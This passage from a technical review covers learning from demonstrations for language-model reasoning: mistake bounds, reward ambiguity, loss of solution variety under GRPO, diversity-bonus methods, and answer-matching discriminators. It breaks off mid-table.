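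A straightforward version of the algorithm is also hard to compute, because it must store a weight for every rule and search all possible texts for the one with the most weight. Two 32-bit parameters allow about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ rules. The algorithm would make at most 64 mistakes while learning, but storing that many weights would take an impractical amount of memory. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical, but they haven't tested one on a language model.

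The bound also requires every demonstration to be correct, because a single faulty one could make the algorithm permanently delete the true rule. When a rule disagrees with the expert, another version of the algorithm lowers its weight instead of deleting the rule, but this version's guarantee needs more demonstrations.

Pour and colleagues extend the theory to infinite lists of rules by replacing $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ with the number of mistakes that an adversary could force. They also find a serious weakness that can arise when no rule on the list is exactly right. In their example, the same question keeps recurring, there are three possible answers, and each of three rules accepts a different pair of them. The set of acceptable answers can change each time, and the learner sees one acceptable answer after each attempt.

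A rule makes a mistake whenever the pair it accepts isn't exactly the true set. In the worst case, any learner makes at least one more mistake than the best rule for every nine rounds, or at least 100 extra over 900 rounds. If the learner instead gets the full set of acceptable answers each round, it can keep the expected excess below two. If it gets one acceptable answer and feedback on whether its own was acceptable, the excess grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it shrinks as a share of them.

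In this comparison, a learner with only demonstrations keeps making extra mistakes at a permanent rate, but one more bit of feedback from a checker, about the learner's own answer, lets it gradually overcome this problem. The comparison also suggests that the weight algorithm depends heavily on having the right rule on the list.

### Giving several answers

A learner can also reduce its risk by giving more than one answer. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. This measure is sensible if a user or a checking program can pick out the correct answer.

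Joshi and colleagues adapt their algorithm to this case. The first answer is the one with the most weight behind it. Each later answer is the one that gains the most weight among rules that reject all the earlier answers. If a rule accepts the expert's answer but none of the algorithm's, its weight is multiplied by $k+1$ instead of 2. The total weight still can't rise, because each of the $k$ answers won over at least as much new weight as the expert's answer would have added at the end. The limit on mistakes, now meaning questions where all $k$ answers are wrong, is

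$$M \le \log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}| = \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\log(k+1)}.$$

For a million rules, this allows 19 mistakes with one answer, 6 with nine answers and 3 with 99. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the benefit of giving multiple responses is larger when the expert makes mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct, and the expert gives the correct one 52% of the time. A policy that guesses between them is right 50% of the time. To get within one percentage point of the expert, it has to learn which answer the expert favours, and doing so with 95% reliability takes about 1,700 demonstrations. A policy that can give two answers gives both, so its response always includes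 the correct one.

More generally, the required number of demonstrations grows as follows, leaving out constant factors and the term for the desired level of confidence.

| Number of answers | Expert always right | Expert of any quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $k$, at least two | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/(\varepsilon\log k)$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/(\varepsilon\log k)$ |

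When the expert is unreliable, halving the permitted error can require four times as many demonstrations if the learner gives one answer, but requires only twice as many if it gives two or more. Chakraborty and Ma explain that a learner with one answer must estimate which possibility is better, while a learner with several only has to cover the possibilities.

These figures apply when one unknown rule is true. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter requirement, that the policy do as well as the expert under every rule on the list at once. A developer might want this because the demonstrations don't determine the rule. The improvement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ still holds under this requirement, but the extra benefit of increasing $k$ can disappear when the permitted error is much smaller than $1/k$.

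There are other reasons not to read these results as describing present training. The theory compares the best of the policy's $k$ answers with a single expert answer, and assumes there is a way to identify the best one. The algorithm also chooses answers that complement each other, whereas developers usually sample them independently from the same policy. The rates for independent sampling are still unknown.

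The results also give no reason to have a policy use a new method for its own sake. If the policy already answers A, adding B as a second answer improves the guarantee only when some surviving rule rejects A.

### Why the reward stays ambiguous

The difficulty of judging B is an instance of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, therefore work with the set of all rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. For the odd-number problem with an expert who always writes A, these are the rewards that satisfy

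$$r(A) \ge r(B), \qquad r(A) \ge r(C), \qquad r(A) \ge r(D).$$

This set includes a reward that gives A and B full marks, one that gives B zero, and a constant reward, which gives every solution the same mark and is useless for training.

More demonstrators can narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. If a second expert who also makes no mistakes writes B, $r(B)$ has to equal $r(A)$. Kim and colleagues also allow for imperfect demonstrators. If a student always writes B, and the developer knows that the student's solutions earn at most 0.1 less than the best possible reward, then $r(B)$ can't be more than 0.1 below $r(A)$. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, because a reward has to fit every demonstrator. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator often does things the earlier ones never did and is known to be close enough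 to optimal. But constant rewards always remain in the set, because every behaviour is optimal when all earn the same.

Kim and colleagues therefore need further conditions to choose a useful reward from the set, and the choice affects how divergent correct solutions are scored. For example, a developer could require the expert's solution to score strictly higher than every other. This excludes the constant reward, but also every reward that treats A and B equally. To penalise C without penalising B, the developer needs to know something about C beyond the fact that no expert wrote it.

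Joshi and colleagues show that a good policy is possible even though demonstrations alone may never identify the true reward. At each step, their algorithm uses a kind of reward, the total weight of the rules that accept an answer, but only to choose the next answer. With the four rules for Traces A to D, this reward is 4 for A, 2 for B, and 1 each for C and D. If the expert keeps writing A, the algorithm does too, and these numbers never change, so B's score of 2 comes entirely from the developer's choice of rules.

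They describe this approach as *reward hedging*. It follows the same alternating pattern as the adversarial methods that train a discriminator alongside the policy. A discriminator can therefore help train an accurate policy even if it misjudges B. However, the guarantee covers only the policy's answers, not the scores the discriminator would give to answers from other sources, so it is less reassuring for a developer who wants to keep the discriminator as a grader after training.

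## Loss of variety among correct solutions, and rewards meant to preserve it

A policy can match the expert's accuracy and still lose most of the correct methods it used before training. Researchers call this loss *diversity collapse*. For example, a policy that used to sum the odd numbers by pairing or by the rule about squares might end up always pairing. The loss does no harm on that problem, because pairing works, but on problems where the remaining method fails, extra attempts tend to repeat the failure.

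Imitation rewards may reduce the variety of correct solutions a policy produces, because they penalise methods that experts didn't use. Policies also lose variety when the training data has only one solution per problem, and even when every correct answer earns the same reward.

### One demonstration per problem

If a dataset pairs each problem with one solution, nothing in it shows that the problem has others. Ju and colleagues tested whether adding more solutions per problem keeps a policy's answers more varied. They used their step-level distance $D$ to find problems with different solutions, and gave a problem with $k$ solutions the score

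$$\max_{i} \; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} D(S_i, S_j).$$

The score is the average distance from the most unusual solution to all the others. If nine of ten solutions are identical and the tenth is at distance 0.5 from each of them, the average over all pairs is 0.1, but the score is 0.5. The problem therefore still counts as having an alternative solution.

They took the 100 problems with the highest scores and chose three very different solutions to each. For comparison, they took 300 random problems with one random solution each. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each set of 300 examples. The two versions did about equally well with a single attempt per problem, but the version trained on three solutions per problem had a 2.80% higher pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) on average over three tests. The largest gain was 4.99%, on the 2024 American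 Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

This fits the idea that training on single solutions narrows a policy, but the effect is modest and the training sets differed in more than the number of solutions. One had problems chosen for their variety, and the other had three times as many. Ju and colleagues also had no answer key for their data, so some of the training solutions may have been wrong.

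### The direction of matching

Supervised fine-tuning and discriminator rewards both push the policy towards the experts' distribution, but they penalise different mismatches. The KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between two distributions, and this average can run over either the experts' solutions or the policy's. The *forward* KL uses the experts':

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p_E(y)\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

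Supervised fine-tuning minimises this because it maximises the average of $\log \pi(y)$ over expert solutions and the rest of the formula doesn't depend on the policy.

A perfect discriminator gives each solution the reward $\log\bigl(p_E(y)/\pi(y)\bigr)$. The policy earns this reward on its own solutions, so its expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_E(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_E).$$

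Maximising the reward therefore minimises the *reverse* KL. The difference is clear if experts pair the numbers (Trace A) 60% of the time, use the rule about squares (Trace B) 40% of the time, and never make the mistake in Trace C.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 0 | 0 |
| 99% A, 1% B | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 100% A | infinite | 0.51 |
| 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | 0.22 | infinite |

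The forward KL becomes infinite when the policy drops a method that experts use. The reverse KL is only 0.51 when the policy drops B, but becomes infinite when the policy writes something that experts never write.

The forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches the experts exactly, so a discriminator reward would ideally preserve the experts' variety. Collapse becomes likely when the policy can't match them exactly. Suppose a small model can write A without mistakes, but makes C's mistake 20% of the time if it also tries to use B. The reverse KL is then lower if the model always writes A, while the forward KL is lower if it keeps using both methods despite the mistakes.

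The reverse direction also makes it difficult to restore a method that has nearly disappeared. If B's share has fallen to 1%, its reward is high, at $\log(0.40/0.01)$, or about 3.7, but only about 8% of groups of eight solutions would contain B. If B's share is zero, the policy never writes it and so never receives the reward.

These results come from the formulas and assume a perfect discriminator. They don't show how often real discriminators make a policy drop a method that experts use.

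### Why equal rewards can still narrow a policy

If a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, A and B earn the same reward, so training should not replace one with the other.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, explain why one method can still disappear. They follow the ratio between the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ of two correct solutions. Without random variation, and without any term that rewards variety, the ratio changes according to

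$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \phi_a - \phi_b,$$

where $\phi$ is the score that the training method gives each solution. In their model of GRPO, correct solutions have equal scores, so the right-hand side is zero and the ratio stays where it started.

Real training relies on small samples, which upset this balance. Suppose the policy uses A and B equally often, and a group of eight happens to contain four A solutions, three B solutions and one wrong solution. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.38, so A is reinforced four times and B only three. The next group may contain more B than A, but nothing in training restores the original ratio. If B's share drifts close to zero, the policy stops writing B, and training can no longer reinforce it. Population geneticists use the same kind of equation to describe how a harmless gene variant can die out by chance.

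Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated this with 12 possible solutions, of which eight were correct and belonged to three strategies. With batches of 16, GRPO typically settled on one solution after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, it still hadn't after 5,000 steps, because larger samples vary less by chance.

Other training methods behave differently in the same analysis. STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions, favours whichever correct solution is already more common, and in the simulation it settled on one almost immediately. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, evens out the probabilities of correct solutions. However, it treats two wordings of the same approach as separate solutions, so even probabilities don't guarantee a variety of approaches.

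The idealised result is probably too favourable to GRPO. In a simple model with one adjustable number per solution, an ordinary training step raises each correct solution's number in proportion to how often that solution appears in the sample. If a sample of ten contains six copies of correct solution A, two of correct solution B and two wrong solutions, A's number rises three times as much as B's. A's probability relative to B's then tends to grow for as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

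*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem called *selection bias*. A correct solution can gain from its reward only if the training sample includes it. The table applies the paper's model to a policy that rarely uses B. Training penalises drift from the original policy, with the penalty set so that a reward of 1 multiplies a solution's weight by 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

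| Solution | Before training | After, if the sample has A and B | After, if the sample has only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 71% | 76% |
| B (correct) | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Wrong solutions | 67% | 22% | 23% |

If the sample misses B, training makes B less likely, even though a checker would have accepted it. With eight attempts, the chance of missing B is 78%, compared with 6% for A.

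Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*, in which common correct solutions gain more probability than rare ones. In the third column, A gains 41 percentage points and B only 4, but A is still ten times as likely as B, as it was before training. Their measure of variety depends only on such ratios, so it doesn't change. In this model, variety is lost because the sample misses some correct solutions.

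*All Roads Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about images, reports that variety fell sharply in the first 20 steps of GRPO training. In the simulation, random drift took thousands of steps to cause collapse. The step sizes aren't comparable, but the speed suggests that something stronger than drift contributed to the fall, such as the advantage that common solutions get from appearing more often in samples.

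### Evidence from repeated attempts

Researchers often look for diversity collapse by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training has made a policy better at its usual method but removed others, the trained policy should outperform the original with one attempt but lose that lead when both get many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2025. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar summarise that work as finding that reinforcement learning mostly gave more weight to solutions the model could already write, and rarely produced new strategies.

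Gai and colleagues later compared models with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model was above or below the untrained one. It includes their proposed remedy, Differential Smoothing.

| Attempts per problem | GRPO | Differential Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
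| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Gai and colleagues found that GRPO's lead disappeared only after more than 2,000 attempts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 1,024 attempts on three sets of competition problems and found every trained model well ahead of the untrained one. This is consistent with Gai and colleagues' result, in which GRPO was also ahead at 1,024. The two results suggest that the loss of variety is real but may matter little to someone who samples 10 or 20 solutions.

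Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of variety. A policy that always pairs the odd numbers has a perfect pass@k on that problem, so pass@k doesn't detect the loss of methods that weren't needed to solve it. With many attempts, lucky guesses can also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. An untrained model that guesses more widely could therefore overtake a trained one without producing a greater variety of sound methods.

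### How much of the collapse comes from imitation

GRPO can lose variety even when a checker is its only source of reward, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. But under ideal conditions, training with the two kinds of reward would lead to different results. The table shows these results for a policy that starts with 50% A, 30% B and 20% C.

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward for every correct answer | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
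| Exact match to experts who use A 60% and B 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Exact match to experts who always use A | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If A and B earn equal rewards, B can be lost only through sampling. When the experts always use A, the reward itself eliminates B, and larger samples would make this more reliable. So imitation is clearly responsible for the loss of a method when experts rarely or never use it, and much less so when they use several methods.

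It is unknown how much this contributes in practice. The experiments on training with several solutions per problem, on GRPO and on discriminators used different models and measured different things, so their results can't be combined to estimate each cause's share. Studies also disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and later reinforcement learning reduced it, while Ju and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning reduced it.

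A direct test would be to train some copies of a model with an outcome reward and others with a discriminator, then count the strategies each copy still uses. Until someone does this, it would be wrong to attribute every loss of variety in a model trained on demonstrations to a divergence penalty.

### Matching a distribution of rewards

One proposed remedy changes the aim of reinforcement learning. Instead of looking for the solutions with the highest reward, the policy learns to write each solution with a probability that depends on its reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use the target

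$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\{\beta\, r(x,y)\}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $r$ is the outcome reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly reward matters. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible text. A small extra network therefore learns to estimate it. Taking logarithms of both sides of the target and squaring the difference gives a loss that is zero when the policy matches the target:

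$$\bigl(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta\, r(x,y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)^2.$$

If solutions A and B are both correct, they get the same reward, so the target distribution keeps the ratio between their probabilities from before training. It doesn't make them equally likely or add methods the model never used.

The target that FlowRL makes central to training is also the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning when a developer maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model. However, developers often make that penalty small or remove it, as Hu and colleagues did.

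In the full method, Zhu and colleagues divide each solution's log-probability by its length, because log-probabilities add up over tokens and become very large in magnitude for long solutions. This changes the target, because two correct solutions of different lengths no longer keep exactly their original ratio. They also rescale rewards within each group and correct for the fact that the sampled solutions come from a slightly older policy.

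Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO and PPO on six sets of mathematics problems, measuring average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL had the best average score, but on one set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. When GPT-4o-mini judged the variety of solutions to AIME problems, FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the next best method.

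The new target isn't enough by itself to produce the accuracy gain. Without the correction for older samples, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, which is worse than GRPO, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the target.

### Different terms for correct and incorrect solutions

An older approach adds a reward for *entropy*, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more texts. This makes correct alternatives more likely, but it also makes wrong solutions more likely.

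Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive how much probability wrong solutions keep. If correct solutions earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and entropy has weight $\varepsilon$, then at the end of training each wrong solution is $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ times as likely as each correct one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that ratio is about 1 to 22,000, but if there were a million possible wrong solutions for every correct one, the policy would still write a wrong one about 98% of the time. Real training also has a term that keeps the policy near the original model, which makes the same problem less extreme.

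Gai and colleagues found that the effect of an entropy reward depends on how many correct solutions a task has. They estimated this number from 200 problems per task and measured how the reward changed pass@8.

| Task | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (a logic puzzle) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
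| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the policy must combine all the given numbers to reach a target, and often many different equations do so. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because exploring alternatives helps more when many of them are correct.

Differential Smoothing tries to avoid this trade-off by treating correct and incorrect solutions differently. It changes each solution's GRPO advantage $A_i$ to

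$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = \begin{cases} A_i - \gamma_p \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct},\\ A_i + \gamma_n \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong}. \end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every correct solution gets a bonus and every wrong one gets a deduction. Both are larger for solutions the policy was less likely to write, which rewards rare correct methods more than common ones and discourages the policy from trying new kinds of error.

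The bonus rewards length as well as unusual choices. For example, if the policy gives a correct solution of 200 tokens an average probability of 0.8 per token, the solution's log-probability is about −45. With $\gamma_p = 0.03$, the value Gai and colleagues used for Countdown, the bonus is 1.34. Lowering the average to 0.75 would raise the bonus to 1.73, while keeping it at 0.8 and lengthening the solution to 300 tokens would raise it to 2.01.

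Gai and colleagues report that Differential Smoothing beat GRPO on mathematics problems by 0.2% to 2.9% with one attempt and by 0.5% to 6.7% with 64. It matched GRPO's 64-attempt result with 16 attempts. However, in their comparison that included the untrained model, Differential Smoothing led GRPO with one attempt and with 512 or more, but was slightly behind with 16, 64 and 128.

### Bonuses for unusual correct solutions

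A rare solution may just be an odd wording of a common method. Other designs therefore compare the solutions in each group and give a bonus to those that differ most from the rest. Hu and colleagues call their version DIVER. Its reward for solution $i$ is

$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\, d_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_i = 1],$$

where $d_i$ is the solution's diversity score, capped at a maximum, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. The last factor is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Hu and colleagues measure diversity by how few phrases a solution shares with the others, by the share of its formulas that appear nowhere else in the group, or by both. They lower $\lambda$ during training so that the policy explores more at the start.

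Accuracy on test problems fell severely when the reward for variety applied to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, instead of only to correct ones. Responses also became much longer because length made them easier to vary. A penalty for length stopped this growth, but accuracy remained poor.

This is probably due to how GRPO rescales rewards within a group. A small bonus can't make a wrong solution worth more than a right one, but on a hard problem, every solution in a group may be wrong. If a group consists of two wrong solutions with bonuses of 0.02 and 0.01, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if one had been right. On such problems, the policy would learn only to make its wrong solutions more unusual.

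The same rescaling affects groups in which every solution is correct. Suppose seven solutions use method A, one uses method B, and only B earns a bonus. B's advantage is +2.65 and each A's is −0.38, however small the bonus. Training then makes the common method less likely even though it is correct, as a developer who wants variety would intend. But the rescaling also means that an error in the diversity measure can have a large effect. If the measure counts a solution that only rewrites A's formulas as a different method, training rewards the rewriting just as strongly.

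Wan and colleagues use such a bonus in DSDR, with a diversity score that averages embedding distance and how unusual the formulas are. They found that a weight of 0.001 worked best. A bonus this small hardly changes the advantages in a group with both right and wrong answers, but it can determine them completely when every answer is right, so it mainly affects training on problems the policy has already mastered.

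DSDR also rewards entropy within correct solutions, so that the policy stays open to small variations on each method. It averages this entropy over tokens, which removes the incentive to write more. Solutions that stand out from the group get a larger share of this reward, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\tau d_i)}{\sum_{j \,\text{correct}} \exp(\tau d_j)}.$$

A larger $\tau$ concentrates the reward on the most unusual correct solutions. With $\tau = 0$, all correct solutions get equal weight.

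*Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety within a single response. Its policy, HDPO, first lists up to five outlines, then chooses one and works it out. It earns a bonus for outlines that differ, but only if its final answer is correct. Unlike Hu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues start the bonus at zero and increase it during training, so that the policy learns to be accurate first. Both teams report gains, so the best time to reward variety is still unclear.

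The table compares these methods with GRPO or a close variant. Each team used its own set of tests, so gains for different methods aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Parameters | GRPO | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER (Hu and colleagues) | 7 billion | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| DSDR (Wan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| DSDR (Wan and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 29.7% | 36.8% |
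| DSDR (Wan and colleagues) | 4 billion | 39.6% | 46.8% |
| HDPO (Cao and colleagues) | 4 billion | 53.8% | 61.0% |

DIVER's advantage was larger with more attempts. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 50.0% of the problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than a method that controls entropy. HDPO's gain may come partly from its first stage, in which the policy learns from a stronger model's examples of listing and choosing outlines.

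Wan and colleagues also removed parts of DSDR to see which mattered. Without the bonus for unusual solutions, average accuracy fell by 5.4 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. Without the weighted entropy reward, it fell by 1.9 and 5.6 points respectively. Both parts seem useful, but which matters more depends on the model.

### When nobody can sort right from wrong

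These results show that a developer with a checker can often improve accuracy and variety together. Imitation rewards are mainly for tasks without a checker, where the same remedies can fail or make the penalty worse.

FlowRL's formula can take any reward, but it keeps A and B in their original ratio only if their rewards are equal. Suppose a learned reward gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5 because B looks unfamiliar. If we use Zhu and colleagues' value of $\beta = 15$ and ignore their adjustments for length and group, the target multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1,800. A policy that matches this target accurately will therefore hardly ever write B.

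The other methods need a decision about which solutions are correct. A developer could use a discriminator and count every solution it scores above some threshold as correct. If B scored below the threshold, DIVER and DSDR would give it no bonus. Differential Smoothing would treat it as a mistake and deduct more from its reward the rarer it was.

DIVER's experiments with wrong answers show that dropping the correctness requirement isn't a safe alternative. A developer without a checker therefore needs other evidence that a solution is correct, and this evidence can't depend on how closely the solution follows the expert's approach.

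## Rewarding the expert's conclusion and leaving the route free

An expert's solution usually ends in an answer, which can be used to check other solutions. If a policy's solution ends in the same answer, it is probably correct, whatever method it used. A developer can therefore reward the policy for matching the expert's answer without requiring it to follow the expert's steps. This only requires a way to compare two answers, which is easy for numbers, harder for sentences and very hard for essays.

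### Labelling solutions by their answers

As mentioned earlier, the current version of Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, counts policy solutions that reach the expert's answer as positive examples for its discriminator. Writing $\mathcal{O}(y)$ for the final answer of a solution $y$, and $y^E$ for the expert's solution to the same problem, the positive examples are

$$\{\,y^E\,\} \;\cup\; \{\,y \sim \pi_\theta : \mathcal{O}(y) = \mathcal{O}(y^E)\,\}.$$

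The negative examples are the policy's solutions that reach a different answer from the expert's, plus corrupted copies of the expert's solutions. For the multiple-choice medical and science questions, a language model writes a plausible argument for each wrong option, in the same format as the correct reasoning.

These labels change the numbers for the odd-number problem completely. Take ten policy solutions in the same proportions as before (five of Trace A, three of Trace B and two of Trace C), ten expert solutions that all use A, and ten corrupted copies of those, which look like C. If the developer limits rewards to between −5 and 5, a perfect discriminator gives these results:

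| Trace | Positive examples | Negative examples | Reward | Advantage | Advantage when all policy solutions were negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 15 | 0 | +5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B (correct, other method) | 3 | 0 | +5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| C (wrong copy) | 0 | 12 | −5 | −2 | −1 |

The divergence penalty on B disappears, and training now pushes down only C. These are exactly the advantages that an outcome reward would give.

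A real discriminator may still rely on the method a solution uses, especially if the policy often makes mistakes with unfamiliar methods. Suppose 14 of 20 policy solutions pair the numbers, ten of them correctly, and six use squares, three of them correctly. If the positive examples are the correct policy solutions plus 20 expert solutions, none of which use squares, then squares make up 9% of the positive examples but 43% of the negative ones. A discriminator that recognised only the method, and was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, would give squares a reward of $\log(0.09/0.43)$, or about −1.55.

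Adding 20 corrupted copies, which all use pairing, reduces this effect. The share of squares among the negative examples falls to 11%, and the reward for using squares rises to about −0.20. Corruptions didn't help B when the labels depended on who wrote a solution, but they help here because they make the expert's method common among the negative examples too.

### What the new labels achieved

Fanconi and colleagues tested the change on grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The third column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one.

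| Labels | Accuracy | Correct ranked above wrong | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 62% | 0.18 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 77% | 0.47 |
| Answer agreement and all corruptions | 56% | 85% | 0.54 |

Answer agreement accounts for the whole gain in the policy's accuracy. The corruptions made the reward better at ranking solutions, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but they did not make the policy trained on it more accurate.

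This result comes from one small model on one set of easy problems, and the researchers didn't measure diversity. As with Wu and colleagues' similar change, the new labels also stop penalising correct solutions that use the expert's own method, so the rise from 31% to 56% doesn't measure the effect of the divergence penalty alone.

Their main experiments, with larger models, also compare rewards that score only the end of a solution, every 15th token or every token. Scoring only the end, once the solution was complete, worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a model reached 85.8% on the word problems when the discriminator scored only the end, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues' explanation is that token-level scores amplify the discriminator's errors.

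A developer who can tell whether two answers agree could also skip the discriminator and give a reward of 1 for agreement. Fanconi and colleagues tested an outcome reward of this kind, which they treat as requiring an external checker. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 89.0% on the word problems, compared with 85.8% for the best learned reward, and it led in all nine combinations by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points. So where answers are easy to compare, the learned reward takes more work and produces a slightly worse policy.

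Unlike an outcome reward, the discriminator can score solutions to a problem without a known answer. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest learned reward, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that token-level rewards had reduced to 38.4%. It would be useful to know whether this selection favours familiar methods, since a user who sees only the top solution might never see a good unusual one.

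### Comparing answers and allowing a tie

R-AIRL's discriminator still scores the whole solution, so the route can affect the reward even if the labels ignore it. Cai and colleagues prevent this by hiding the trace from the discriminator. Their method, RARO, gives the discriminator, called the critic, a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic writes out its own reasoning, then guesses which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains a single language model as both policy and critic.

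For mathematics, the rewards are as follows:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The tie matters most when the policy's answer is correct. If both answers are 100, a critic that had to choose could only guess, so the policy would get 1 or 0 at random. In a group of eight correct solutions, training would then discourage about half. With a tie, all eight get 0.6, whether they used pairs or squares.

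The critic's reward encourages it to declare a tie when it can barely tell the expert's answer from the policy's. If it can identify the expert's answer with probability $p$, it gets an average reward of $p$ for picking and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie is better when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.55. If the policy answers 90 and the expert answers 100, a critic that can do the sum will nearly always identify the expert's answer, so it picks that answer and the policy gets no reward.

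However, the critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's answer, not for judging whether both answers are correct. If the expert always writes fractions and the policy writes 1.6 instead of 8/5, a critic that has learned this habit can get a reward of 1 by picking the fraction, and the policy gets nothing for its correct answer. The prompt's instruction to determine which answer is correct works against this, but training gradually changes how the critic responds to it. With short answers, the damage is small because the policy can switch to fractions and keep its method.

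Cai and colleagues removed the tie option in one experiment, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so chance alone could produce a difference of about this size, and the benefit of ties remains uncertain. Comparing answers in pairs may matter more than allowing ties, since accuracy was 36.9% with a critic that judged each answer separately.

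After about 150 training steps, the critic judged around 70% of comparisons to be ties. That seems too many for a policy that ended up solving only 41% of test problems. Unless the policy did far better on its training problems, the critic must have failed to distinguish many wrong answers from the expert's, giving them the same 0.6 reward as correct ones.

### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

The table gives RARO's main results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown (with a target of 24) and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. GPT-5 graded the poems from 0 to 100 and judged whether each was better than the expert's. The third row gives results for a reward based on the probability the policy assigns to the expert's answer after writing its own trace.

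| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poem grade | Poems better than the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
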